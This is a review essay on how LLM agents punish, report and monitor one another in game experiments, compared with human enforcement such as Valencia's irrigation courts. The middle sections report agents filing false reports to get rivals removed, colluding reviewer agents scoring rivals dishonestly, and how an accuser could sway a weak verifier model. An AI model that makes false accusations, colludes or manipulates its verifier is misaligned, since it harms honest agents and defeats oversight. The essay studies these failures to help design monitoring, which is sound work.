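The option to punish lowered the models' final contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. In the human experiments that Teo used for comparison, it raised them by about twelve, from 3.0 to 15.2. The models had less room to improve because their contributions had never collapsed. The 7-billion-parameter model gave 15.6 tokens without punishment and could have added at most 4.4. But the largest model had room for an increase as large as the one in the human experiments, and it still gave slightly less when it could punish.

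At three model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. Researchers often attribute such antisocial punishment among people to blind revenge, which can start a feud. In Teo's groups, though, agents that had been punished were hardly any more or less likely to punish in the next round. The 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models also punished high contributors in round 1, before there was anything to avenge. Teo concludes that the models target the most conspicuous contributor by reflex, but this does not fit the 7-billion-parameter model, which punished low contributors in round 1 and high contributors over the whole game.

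There may be a simpler reason for the lack of revenge. The punishment prompt in Teo's appendix lists what each player contributed in the current round but doesn't mention earlier punishment. An agent that saw only this prompt could not have known that it had been punished, whereas people in the original experiments at least knew that someone had punished them.

The models may not have treated the points as penalties. A small model asked to give each of three contributions a number from 0 to 10 might give the largest contribution the largest number, as if grading them. This is a guess, but Teo reports that the targeting changed considerably with the wording of the prompt, and he asks for a replication before anyone relies on the result.

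Teo also warns that the software recorded a zero whenever it could not find a number in an agent's free-text reply. The punishment totals are therefore lower bounds. He thinks the spurious zeros matter little for comparisons between targets and between rounds. But scattered zeros would tend to pull a correlation towards zero, so they could hide some retaliation.

### Rules that leave the punishing to someone else

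In these games, the experimenter had decided that agents could punish and how much it would cost them. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan, 2026) examined whether agents would make punishment part of their own rules. It used six agents running on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, in a public goods game, a trading game and a grid where agents gathered resources for building projects. Every ten rounds, an overseer in the program removed the agent with the worst record.

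Some groups had no rules, while others wrote their own. In the groups that wrote their own, each agent could propose up to two amendments every ten rounds, and all the agents then voted without debate. Other groups received fixed rules from an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly revised candidate rules and kept those that scored well in simulation. The score rewarded wealth and survival in the public goods game and deducted points for punishment.

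The search produced three rules for that game. Agents were to contribute all ten of their tokens, announce that they would do so, and spend one token punishing anyone who had given less, up to one token a round. None of the 30 groups that wrote their own rules proposed anything like the third rule. Niranjani and colleagues say this is because self-governing groups are reluctant to sanction their own members.

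That explanation does not fit the rest of the results. In 29 of the 30 groups, the agents adopted penalties, such as cutting a member's share for contributing too little, but they avoided paying for the penalties themselves. They wrote as if the program would apply penalties automatically, but it had no mechanism for doing so. The agents only read the rules and decided whether to comply.

The zero out of 30 is also less striking than it looks. Only the ten public goods groups had an action designed for paid punishment. The grid offered attacking and stealing as rough equivalents, and the trading game had nothing similar. The count comes from a keyword search of adopted rules, so it could miss proposals that groups rejected. The overseer in the public goods game also removed the poorest player, so an agent that spent tokens on punishment became poorer than it would have been as a bystander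 and raised its own risk of removal.

Agents with no rules, however, apparently did punish each other. Niranjani and colleagues report a conflict score of zero for every public goods run, and their appendix defines that score as the share of tokens spent on punishment, but their other figures suggest otherwise. In one set of runs, they set the multiplier to 1, so the pot paid out exactly what went in and only punishment should have reduced a group's total wealth. Yet the groups without rules ended about 13 per cent poorer than those with the evolved rules. At four tokens destroyed for each one spent, this would take nearly 60 tokens of punishment over 40 rounds. By the same calculation, groups that wrote their own rules spent about 11 tokens and those with the evolved rules almost none. The overall scores of individual runs are also lower than a conflict score of zero would give, by about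 the amount that this punishment would explain.

With the original multiplier of 1.5, the evolved rules gave the best results, but it is unclear whether the punishment rule helped. Agents nearly always contributed everything, so they had little reason to punish each other. The threat of punishment may have kept them contributing, or they may have just followed the first rule. Nobody ran the game without the punishment rule to find out.

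The fixed rules did badly when contributing stopped being worthwhile. Niranjani and colleagues lowered the multiplier to 0.75, so that every token put into the pot lost a quarter of its value. The agents with evolved rules, which were reliably enforced, kept contributing and scored 0.477, lower than groups with no rules (0.513) and groups that wrote their own (0.536).

### Paying for sanctions in a market

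Ng and Shen put 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 into a simulated market for 200 rounds. Each agent could produce only one of three goods and gained only from consuming the other two, so it had to trade. The recipient of an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. From round 51, the researchers added agents programmed to cheat, and by the end there were 16 of them.

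The market ran once under each of eight sets of rules. In one, an agent could give up one unit of its own utility (the score it was trying to maximise) to take three from any other agent. Everyone saw an announcement, but the target did not learn who was responsible. This version came last, with honest agents accumulating an average of 685 units each, compared with 1,209 when agents could only communicate and 1,556 when they could hand a trade to a neutral mediator that carried out both sides.

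Ng and Shen blame second-order free riding. But if agents had just ignored the option to punish, the market should have done about as well as the one with communication alone. After 50 rounds, before any cheats had arrived, it was already behind by 189 units to 318. Too much punishment could explain the gap. Each unit spent on punishment destroys four, so spending about two thirds of a unit per agent per round would be enough. Ng and Shen do not report how many sanctions agents imposed, so this explanation is no better established than theirs. Each version was run only once, so chance may also have played a part.

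A complaints system came second to last, with 852 units. Filing a complaint cost one unit, and a successful complainant received three in compensation, a net gain of two. Ng and Shen nevertheless report that agents rarely brought cheats to judgment. They suggest that the fee and the extra two-unit fine for an invalid complaint deterred victims.

### Norm or imitation

Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) point out in *Behavior is Not Enough* that a group of agents can contribute steadily and penalise those who do not without having a norm, because the same behaviour could come from copying or from calculating rewards. They follow a standard account in which a norm also requires shared expectations about both what others typically do and what one ought to do.

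To look for these, they had 12 agents play a public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds, using four small models. After each round they privately asked every agent what contribution was typical and what was acceptable. The answers within a population grew closer over time, with more agreement on what was typical than on what was acceptable. An agent that had given less than it called acceptable tended to give more in the next round. This held for three of the models but not for GPT-4o-mini, which declined to name an acceptable amount about a quarter of the time.

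Muralidharan and colleagues went further than the other experiments by asking agents what contribution is acceptable. Teo had agents predict what the others would contribute, but did not ask what anyone ought to contribute. The answers still do not show that the agents had a norm. Muralidharan and colleagues put each agent's answers into its later prompts, and asking the questions alone raised contributions in all four models, by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens out of ten. An agent that reads its own statement that seven tokens is acceptable, and then gives seven, may only be staying consistent with that text. Muralidharan and colleagues do not treat the answers as human-like mental states.

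Their agents enforced contributions by rating each other, which cost the rater nothing. Agents that gave less than their groupmates received lower ratings and fewer chances to start a group, but this barely changed what they gave next. Discussion within the group had a much larger effect. One of the four models was the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, which in Teo's game punished high contributors more than low ones. The ratings results combine all four models, so they are only loosely comparable with Teo's, but they fit the suspicion that some of Teo's agents misunderstood the purpose of the points.

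By this standard, the evidence for a norm of punishing is weaker than the evidence for a norm of contributing. Agents would have to expect each other to punish free riders, and to think that they should, but no one in these studies asked them whether they did. The groups in Niranjani and colleagues' experiment could have written such an expectation into their rules, but none did.

### How much the prompt decides

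Changing the story around a game had uneven effects. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recast their game as a community project and renamed the group with sanctions the "Accountable Group". Llama-3.3-70B behaved much as before, but o1-mini's rate of free riding fell from 69 to 46 per cent in a single run. In Teo's game without punishment, cooperative or competitive wording made no difference on average, though the competitive version led larger models to open with lower contributions and smaller ones with higher. Training had a larger effect, as models trained to follow instructions initially gave considerably more than versions without that training.

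Teo also tested four names for the same sanction. With the 14-billion-parameter model, final contributions ranged from 5.9 tokens when the prompt called it "points" to 10.7 when it was "punishment". That difference is about twice as large as the effect of adding the sanction. No name did consistently better across model sizes, and Teo concludes that the sanction's cost, rather than its name, lowers contributions. But the wording alone changed contributions so much that the effect of the cost is hard to discern.

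The marketplace prompt told agents that they had no obligation to cooperate and that their only goal was to maximise their own utility. An agent that refuses to pay for enforcement under that prompt is following instructions, so its refusal is weak evidence of what it would do without them.

The experiments show that LLM agents will spend tokens to reward and punish others, at least when the game offers the option, but not that they will spend them consistently. Depending on the model and the setting, agents punished almost nobody, punished the wrong members, or appear to have punished so much that the whole group ended up worse off. An operator could try to make punishment more reliable by requiring it in the prompt, as the evolved rules did. Agents followed those rules' instruction to contribute, even after contributing had begun to lose them money. It is still unclear whether they would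 also have followed the instruction to punish, because hardly any of them gave the others a reason to.

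## AI agents that report one another, and the false reports that follow

If agents will not reliably punish free riders at their own expense, an operator could pay them to monitor each other. Fines could cover the payments, but on an open platform an agent that owes a fine can leave and rejoin under another name. In *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018) designed a scheme in which agents earn tokens by checking each other's posts and spend them on posting. The scheme needs neither fines nor money from the operator.

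### Earning the right to post

In each round, one randomly chosen agent pays a token to post something on a website. Some posts break a rule, for instance by including a copyrighted image. Other agents can volunteer to check the post before it appears, and the system picks one of them at random. Checking takes effort, and the monitor receives tokens only if it finds a violation, in which case the system discards the post.

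The reward depends on how common violations are. If one post in five is bad, a monitor that finds one receives five tokens, so a check earns one token on average, which is the price of a post. The poster pays its token to a random agent, and a random agent with enough tokens pays the monitor, so the total number of tokens never changes. If the operator collected the fees and paid the rewards itself, the total would rise sharply after a run of discoveries and shrink when monitors found few violations. Since every post gets one check, each agent checks about as many posts as it submits.

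Tokens are useful only for posting, so an agent with many has little reason to earn more, while an agent with few may be unable to pay when it wants to post. An agent's best strategy is therefore to volunteer to monitor whenever it has fewer tokens than some threshold. Alechina and colleagues prove that if there are enough agents, and they care enough about the future, none can gain more than a negligible amount by deviating while the others follow this strategy. Some agent then checks every post, and no violation gets through. An agent that never monitors still receives the occasional token from a poster, but it runs out more often.

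In another equilibrium, nobody volunteers and every post goes up unchecked. The operator has to announce the better equilibrium and hope that enough agents follow it. It also has to choose the right number of tokens, because agents often lack the tokens to post if there are too few, and nobody volunteers once the average stock reaches the threshold.

In simulations, the distribution of tokens stayed close to the theoretical prediction with as few as 1,000 agents, but strayed about ten times further from it with 100. The agents were programmed to always volunteer when they had fewer than five tokens, so the simulations show that tokens circulate properly but don't test whether agents would choose to monitor.

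### Deliberate violations

That version assumes that agents break the rule by accident. When agents benefit from breaking it, perfect enforcement is impossible. If monitors caught every bad post, agents would stop submitting them. The monitors would then earn no rewards and stop checking, and agents would again benefit from submitting bad posts.

The scheme therefore leaves a random selection of posts unchecked. Suppose a good post is worth 1 to the poster and a bad one 2. If the system checks half of all posts, a bad one gets through half the time and is worth 1 on average, the same as a good one. The operator chooses a tolerable share of bad posts, say 5 per cent, and sets the reward for finding one at 20 tokens. If the share rises to 10 per cent, the system checks three posts in four, and a bad post becomes worth less than a good one. If it falls to 4 per cent, the system checks only three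 in eight, and a bad post is again worth more. The scheme needs some violations to keep its monitors checking, and in this example half of the bad posts still reach the site.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a related puzzle from research on inspections, in which a heavier penalty for violators makes the inspector check less often in equilibrium, while the rate of compliance depends only on the inspector's own payoffs. An inspector that checks only when it benefits from checking will check less once the penalty starts to deter people. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) finds instead that heavier penalties can only help the auditor. The results probably differ because this auditor commits to a rate of checking in advance and cannot lower it later. Alechina and colleagues also rely on commitment, since their operator announces its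 formula for checking.

### Why these monitors need no monitor

A monitor in this scheme has to show the offending post, and Alechina and colleagues assume that anyone can confirm the violation at almost no cost. A monitor therefore earns nothing by making a false accusation or by keeping quiet about a real violation. Agents could agree to approve each other's bad posts, but they cannot choose their monitors. In a system of 1,000 agents, a member of a group of 51 would draw a monitor from the same group 5 per cent of the time. If three monitors had to agree, all three would belong to the group about once in 8,500 posts.

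Alechina and colleagues conclude that nobody has to check the monitors. This holds only if a check always finds the violation and nobody can dispute the evidence, conditions that are hard to meet when the rule forbids, say, misleading advertisements. The same researchers proposed another scheme in 2017 for rules that members interpret differently, and they accept that it could count as monitoring the monitors. They also assume that agents want tokens. In the version where the agents keep the accounts themselves, the system stops if any two disagree about who holds what, so a single agent could shut it down by lying.

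### Agents that report their competitors

Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested disputable rules on language models in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*. Their agents competed for 15 rounds and could report each other for breaking the rules. Reporting was free and earned no reward, but a report could get the accused agent removed, after which that agent earned nothing.

| Setting | Agents | How an agent earns | Source of the rules |
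|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing on social media | 16 to 64 | Votes from 64 simulated users for its advertisement | Meta's advertising policies |
| Chatbot competition | 16 to 64 | Beating a paired rival in a vote of five simulated users | OpenAI's usage policies |
| Fishery | 4 to 20 | Fish caught, up to 100 a round, from a shared lake | A United Nations code for responsible fishing |

Half the agents in each run were meant to behave well and half badly. Ye and Steinhardt created the badly behaved agents by fine-tuning a model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on bad advice and insecure code, neither of which concerned marketing, chatbots or fish. Earlier work had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave on unrelated tasks. The well-behaved agents were copies of the same model trained on good advice and secure code. In other runs, Ye and Steinhardt used prompts to produce the bad behaviour.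 The mildest told agents to win by any means, a second hinted that they could use enforcement to remove rivals, and a third told them outright to file reports for that purpose.

At first, any report led to immediate removal. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the agents with bad training filed a much larger share of false reports than the others, and rule-abiding agents were removed nearly as fast as violators. In the fishery, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt found a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment with GPT-OSS-120B.

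They interpret the difference as strategic. A marketing agent gains from the removal of any competitor, honest or not, because the number of votes is limited. In the fishery, an agent has a particular reason to remove agents that overfish. Under the simulation's formula, the lake can regrow at most 225 fish a round, so three agents taking the maximum would be enough to deplete it. The agents' written reasoning supports this interpretation. One marketing agent reported a rival because "it's always good to eliminate competition", and only agents with the bad training reasoned openly like this.

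Other results fit less well. False reports did not become more common when there were more competitors, or when agents could see more of their rivals' posts. Fishery agents could also see exactly how much everyone had caught, which must make violations easier to identify than in advertising copy. The chatbot prompt also encouraged reporting. Few agents filed reports in early trials, so Ye and Steinhardt added a reminder to think about improving one's standing on the leaderboard and about whether the last opponent had broken a rule. All the agents saw this reminder, so it cannot explain why those with bad training abused reporting more, but it did mention leaderboard standing and rule-breaking together.

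The count of false reports is probably somewhat too high. A report counted as false if another model, GPT-5-mini, had not flagged the accused agent. When Ye and Steinhardt compared GPT-5-mini with a stronger judge, it had missed between a fifth and a quarter of the violators that the stronger judge found.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, found that models without any harmful training also misuse the power to judge competitors. They simulated an academic conference in which 50 agents submitted papers and reviewed each other's, and two groups of five had agreed to help their own members. A reviewer could give a rival's paper a dishonestly low score, at a 1 per cent risk of being audited and banned for two rounds. DeepSeek agents outside the groups did so in 12 to 20 per cent of their opportunities, and group members did so in 75 to 80 per cent. When Li and colleagues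 told group members to count only their own papers, their rate was still 39 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for outsiders. But the prompt offered dishonest scoring as an option, whereas Ye and Steinhardt's fine-tuned agents came up with the abuse themselves.

### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms.

1. Remove on report. Any accusation removes the accused.
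2. Verify first. A small language model looks at the accused agent's last three rounds and the reporter's reason, and removes the accused only if it is sure of a violation.
3. Penalise rejected reporters. The same, but if the verifier rejects a report, the reporter is the one removed.
4. Weight by reputation. Each agent has a reputation based on its past reports. A report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused, and the verifier looks at the case only when that score reaches a threshold.
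5. Escalate. Reputation works in the same way, but each false report costs more than the one before.

They scored each mechanism by tracking the share of violators and the share of rule-abiding agents it had removed by each round. Plotting the first share against the second gives a curve, and the score is the area under that curve divided by the area under the curve for random removal over the same range. Random removal therefore scores 1, and a mechanism that steadily removes 40% of violators for every 20% of rule-abiding agents scores 2.

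| Setting | Bad agents | Remove on report | Verify first | Penalise reporters | Reputation | Escalate | Verification cost of escalating (verify first = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 | 0.76 |
| | Told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 | 0.96 |
| | Hint of abuse | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 | 0.70 |
| | Told to abuse | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 | 1.71 |
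| Chatbots | Fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 | 0.63 |
| | Told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 | 0.96 |
| | Hint of abuse | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 | 0.93 |
| | Told to abuse | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 | 0.75 |
| Fishery | Fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 | 1.06 |
| | Told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 | 1.40 |
| | Hint of abuse | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 | 1.30 |
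| | Told to abuse | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 | 0.69 |

Penalising rejected reporters came first in five of the twelve rows and had the highest average, about 3.0. It works well when bad agents file enough false reports to get removed. But it also removes honest agents that make a mistake, or whose correct report the verifier wrongly rejects. Against the fine-tuned chatbots, it did worse than random removal. Escalation averaged about 2.8, came first or second in eleven rows, and never scored below 1.77. Ye and Steinhardt recommend it to operators who don't know what kind of bad agent to expect, which seems reasonable.

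The smaller differences in the table mean little, because scores can vary this much between tests. Escalation scored 2.76 against the fine-tuned marketing agents in the table, which is based on eight runs per setting, but 3.40 in a separate test with four runs per setting.

The savings on verification are also uneven. Escalation used fewer verifier tokens than checking every report in eight of the twelve settings, but considerably more in some of the others. Across all twelve, it averaged 0.99 times as many tokens as checking every report, and penalising reporters averaged 0.95 times as many. A mechanism that removes fewer agents leaves more of them to file reports, which may have offset some of the savings.

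It is also unclear whether these penalties deterred anyone. Agents read in the prompt that reports could get the target banned, but read nothing about consequences for the reporter. They saw a list of who had been removed, but never learned who had reported whom or which reports the verifier had checked. This secrecy prevents the personal revenge that ruined cooperation in Nikiforakis's experiments, but it also means that an agent couldn't know its reputation had collapsed. The better mechanisms probably worked by ignoring or removing false reporters, not by changing their behaviour.

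### How a reputation falls

Weighting reports by the reporter's record is an older idea. *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (2017) describes an algorithm that learns how accurately each user flags false stories, and it kept working in experiments even when most users were trying to mislead it. Ye and Steinhardt's version starts every agent as if it had already filed two valid reports and one false one:

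reputation = (2 + valid reports) / (3 + valid reports + penalty)

A new agent therefore has a reputation of 2/3, or 0.67. This is also the threshold for verification, so one report from a newcomer is enough to have the accused checked. The penalty depends on *f*, the number of false reports:

- symmetric: *f*
- asymmetric: 3*f*
- escalating: 3 × (1 + 2 + … + *f*)

After four valid and four false reports, the numerator is 6 in every case. The symmetric penalty is 4, which gives 6/11, or 0.55. The asymmetric penalty is 12, which gives 6/19, or 0.32. The escalating penalty is 3 × 10 = 30, which gives 6/37, or 0.16. If the agent keeps alternating between valid and false reports, its reputation changes as follows.

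| Valid and false reports | Symmetric | Asymmetric | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 4 of each | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 20 of each | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 100 of each | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The first two penalties and the credit for valid reports all grow in proportion to the number of reports, so reputation settles at a fixed level. The escalating penalty grows with the square of the number of false reports, so it outgrows the credit for valid reports and reputation falls towards zero.

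An agent can offset false reports with valid ones. To stay at 0.67 or above, it needs two valid reports for each false one under the symmetric rule and six under the asymmetric rule. Out of 300 reports, it could file 100 false ones under the symmetric rule, 42 under the asymmetric rule, and only nine under escalation.

Escalation also penalizes honest agents. Suppose an agent reports in good faith and the verifier rejects one report in twenty. Under escalation, its reputation falls below the threshold after about 120 reports and keeps falling, so the most diligent monitors eventually lose their influence. The simulations lasted 15 rounds, probably too few for this to matter. A platform that ran for months would need some way for old mistakes to expire.

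Escalation also depends on agents being unable to start again. Removed agents in the simulations stayed out, but on an open platform a discredited reporter could return under a new name with its reputation reset to 0.67. Alechina and colleagues dealt with this by giving newcomers no tokens. Giving new reporters a low reputation would similarly make returning less attractive, but honest newcomers would also struggle to get anyone checked.

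### The verifier that nobody checks

Four of the five mechanisms depend on the small language model that verifies reports, Qwen3-0.6B. It has 0.6 billion parameters, while the agents it judges run on a model with 80 billion. Ye and Steinhardt chose it because a large verifier would be too expensive at scale. Its decisions determine which agents are removed and which reports count as valid, so its mistakes affect every agent's reputation. An agent that correctly reports subtle violations could lose its reputation because the verifier misses them.

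The accuser can also sway the verifier, whose prompt includes the accuser's reason for the report. The prompt that hinted at abuse advised agents to make their reports look reasonable, but no agent in the experiments tried to manipulate the verifier itself. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated adversary could. They tested their scoring judge against a stronger model but report no such test for the verifier.

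The verifier meets at most part of one of Bovens's requirements. It is prompted to give a short explanation of each decision, but the accused agent never sees the explanation. The accused cannot appeal, and nobody reviews or reverses a removal. An operator could replace the verifier, but the design includes no way for the operator to know when to do so.

Even a careful verifier may struggle to identify the agent at fault when several have worked on the same task. *AgentSoV* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for finding the step at which a group of agents went wrong, from the record of a task known to have failed. The two methods whose scores it quotes found the right step in at most 28 per cent of one set of cases and 43 per cent of another. Agents that report each other for such failures would often accuse the wrong agent, even without bad intent.

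### What a limited budget for checking buys

A better verifier costs more to run. *HALLMARK* (2026), which compares tools for spotting faulty citations, puts the cost of a language model at about a hundred times that of rule-based checks. Letting the model use tools multiplies the cost by another two to five without a matching gain in accuracy. In tests on financial questions, *BudgetVerify* (2026) found that sending only some answers to the most expensive checks could match or beat sending all of them, possibly because the strongest verifier sometimes changed answers that were already right.

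False alarms also make enforcement more burdensome, especially when violations are rare. Suppose a verifier catches 90 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else. If half the agents break the rules, nine out of ten flagged agents are guilty, but the share falls to about one in three if only one agent in twenty breaks them. Ye and Steinhardt deliberately made half the agents in their populations bad, so on a more honest platform the same mechanisms would remove more innocent agents for each violator caught. *HALLMARK* recommends language-model verifiers only where faults are common or a person reviews the results.

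An operator can save money by checking only a sample, but reaching a conclusion then takes longer. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) reports an experiment on maths problems in which checking a tenth of the answers cut a language-model judge's computing time from about an hour and three quarters to ten minutes. But in the same set-up, certifying that the error rate was acceptable took about 700 rounds instead of 70.

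The sample need not grow with the amount of activity. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing companies that run language models, shows that the number of random checks needed depends on how often the company cheats and how sure the auditor wants to be. If a company cheats on a tenth of requests and a check always detects it, 29 checks give a 95 per cent chance of catching the company. If a check has only a 1 per cent chance of detecting cheating when it is present, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks, which is still very few for a service that handles billions of requests a day. Sampling saves less work when there are many agents, because each needs its own sample. Checking 64 agents this way would take 1,856 checks even if every check always detected cheating, more than the 960 actions that 64 agents take in 15 rounds.

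Choosing which answers to check can make a limited checking budget more effective. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), 75.8 per cent of answers were accurate without any checking. Verifying the longest answers first, because invented ones tend to be wordy, raised accuracy to between 79.2 and 87.6 per cent, depending on the budget. Choosing answers by the model's own uncertainty about each word raised it to between 81.7 and 90.2 per cent.

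Targeted audits may work less well on a model that is still learning. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) tested audits during training and found random ones as efficient as those aimed at suspicious answers. As the model changed, more of its answers looked suspicious, so the targeted audits covered 8.2 per cent of answers instead of the planned 5. Slightly more answers than expected also fell just below the audit threshold. When the expected penalty was the same, frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones.

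An operator could also spend part of the budget on checking the verifier. If the verifier gets a tenth of its decisions wrong, and a stronger model rechecks 29 of them at random, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of the 29 is a mistake. Measuring the error rate with any precision would take a few hundred rechecks. That would cost much less than using the stronger model on every report, but it only works if the stronger model does not make the same mistakes as the verifier.

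## Human monitors and the people they answer to

The small model that verified reports in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations answered to nobody. Human monitors usually answer to the people who appoint them, pay them and can dismiss them, so a monitor who wants to keep the job has reason to please those people. This encourages honest monitoring if those people benefit from it, but not if they are the ones being inspected.

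### Neighbours on a canal

In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) studied communities that had shared water, pasture or forest for generations without ruining it. Several were groups of farmers in dry eastern Spain who share irrigation canals. In 1435, 84 of them met in a monastery in Valencia to approve rules on who could take water, who would maintain the canals, which officials they would elect and what fines rule-breakers would pay. Some of the region's rules were already centuries old by then.

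In Valencia's usual system for dry periods, water passes from farm to farm in a fixed order, from the head of the canal to its tail. When it reaches a farmer, he opens his gate, takes as much as his crops need without wasting any, and lets the rest flow on. A farmer who is not ready misses his turn and has to wait for the next round.

The next farmer in line therefore waits by the canal anyway, and he is the first to lose if his neighbour takes too long. The neighbour is also there and can see whether the next farmer opens his gate early. Each deters the other from cheating without spending extra time on it. This depends on the rule the farmers chose. If each of them could take a fixed volume of water whenever he liked, someone would have to measure it.

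Ostrom points to another private benefit of watching. Many people will keep a rule only as long as most others do. Even if he catches nobody, a farmer who watches his neighbours learns whether they are complying, which helps him decide whether to comply himself.

### Guards who work for the farmers

Neighbours see only their own stretch of canal, so guards also patrol the rest. In Valencia, the farmers on each canal meet every two or three years to elect a chief executive, the syndic, who must own and farm land on that canal. He appoints the guards, and the farmers pay them through their water fees. Farmers waiting for their turn to take water can watch the guards at work, and a syndic who shares out the water unfairly can lose his job.

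Anyone with a complaint against a farmer, a guard or a syndic can take it to a water court, which meets every Thursday outside Valencia's cathedral. The syndics of seven canals are the judges, but the one whose canal is involved takes no part in the decision. This arrangement is demanding by Bovens's standards, because officials have to explain themselves in public to judges who do not run their canal, and the farmers can vote the syndic out. In nearby Murcia, which has about 30 canal communities, officials put the names of all the syndics and inspectors into two bowls and draw a new court every month, so a farmer cannot know far in advance who will hear his case.

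Some records of fines survive from Castellón, where farmers organised their irrigation in much the same way. Guards brought about two thirds of the 441 fines in 1443 and the 499 in 1486, and farmers brought the rest. Ostrom estimates that 1,000 or so irrigators each had about 25 chances a year to steal water. Only about 200 fines a year were for taking water illegally, so the recorded rate of theft was below 1 per cent. The guards must have missed some thefts, but even if there were four times as many as recorded, irrigators stole water on only about 3 per cent of their chances.

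In Castellón, the syndic received two thirds of each fine and the accuser one third, which looks dangerous because both earned more when there were more convictions. Alechina and colleagues could safely reward their monitors for finding violations because a monitor had to produce the offending post. Water that has soaked into a field is much weaker evidence. But although the rules allowed far more, the fines usually came to a few pennies, so a false accusation earned very little. The farmers could also get rid of a bad guard.

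Ostrom gives a different reason for the low fines. A farmer who steals water in a desperate week normally follows the rules, and a harsh penalty might make him resentful and less willing to follow them. The records do contain one apparent feud. In 1486 one farmer made five accusations and faced 13, and members of two families were behind ten of these 18 cases. But such quarrels were very rare, whereas revenge was common in Nikiforakis's experiments.

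Irrigation societies in the northern Philippines compensate their officials differently, by giving them plots of land at the tail end of the canal, where water arrives last. The officials' crops suffer if farmers upstream take too much, so they have a reason to make sure water reaches the end of the canal, and they gain nothing by accusing anyone.

From cases like these, Ostrom drew the principle that monitors "are accountable to the appropriators or are the appropriators", where appropriators are the people who use the resource. In practice, monitors may answer to only some of these users. In Alicante, an elected commission employs the guards, but a farmer needed 1.2 hectares of land to vote for it, and 63 per cent of farms had less than one hectare.

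A monitor who answers to the users will enforce only what the users want. In the Japanese village of Yamanaka during the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone took wood illegally from the common forest, and inspectors kept quiet out of sympathy. The forest survived because the villagers took no more than they desperately needed. In another village, Shiwa, a severe drought tempted even the guards to break the dikes and steal water, so all the adult men patrolled every night and watched each other. This removed the need for more guards to watch the guards, but a village can keep up such patrols only for a short period, such as one dry season.

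Ostrom derived her principles from communities that had lasted, so these cases alone cannot show that accountable monitors were the reason they lasted. Later in the book she compares them with failures, but the communities differed in many ways besides monitoring. Most were also small places where people knew each other and expected to stay.

### A fund for punishment

Watching takes more effort when people are strangers or offences are hard to see, and a group may then prefer a single enforcer. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) compares peer punishment with pool punishment, in which members pay into a fund before anyone has broken a rule. Pool punishment therefore costs money even when there is nobody to punish, just as a county must pay its sheriff in a year without crime.

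In the four-player example, if everyone contributes to the pot and pays the levy of 1.25 tokens for an enforcer, each player ends the round with 30.75. A player who contributes but skips the levy ends with 32, and the other three must pay 1.67 tokens each. If a second player skips it too, the remaining two pay 2.50 each, and if a third does, the last one pays all 5. She is then in the same position as the lone punisher, and once she stops paying, nothing deters free riders. A fine of 2 tokens for skipping the levy would prevent this, because the first player to stop paying would save only 1.25.

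The fund also makes second-order free riders easier to find, because a missing payment to it is visible immediately, even when everyone contributes to the public good.

In the model, pool punishment replaces peer punishment if the fund also punishes members who do not pay into it. Otherwise, peer punishment prevails, but cooperation is less stable. In the laboratory, most people who could use either kind of punishment likewise chose the fund, provided that it also punished those who left the punishing to others.

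The extra stability costs the four players in the example 5 tokens a round even when everyone complies and the enforcer has nothing to do. This lowers their normalised efficiency from 1 to 0.90, whereas peer punishment would then cost them nothing. But few players in the laboratory went back to peer punishment, because the fund would have punished them for leaving. The same rule protects a lazy or dishonest enforcer, since a member who withholds payment in protest looks just like one who is dodging the levy.

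People do not always want an authority that can punish second-order free riders. When players could move between communities, they were biased against such authorities, and this bias cost them money. The bias may depend on how people choose, for example by moving or by voting.

A group can also give the job of punishing to one of its members. *Constraining Free Riding in Public Goods Games* describes an experiment in which letting one person punish raised cooperation as much as letting everyone punish, and left the group with higher profits. A lone punisher avoids duplicated effort but has to see what people are doing. Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2015), in *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, let players move between different systems of punishment and varied how well they could observe each other's contributions. The success of central punishment depended on the combination of what people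 could observe and how far the group avoided antisocial punishment.

### A monitor whom the group elected

People may also respond differently to a punisher depending on how she got the job. In *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans* (Baldassarri and Grossman, 2011), Ugandan farmers played a public goods game with a monitor who could punish them. Some groups elected their monitor, while others got one at random. Both kinds of monitor had the same powers, but farmers contributed more under an elected one.

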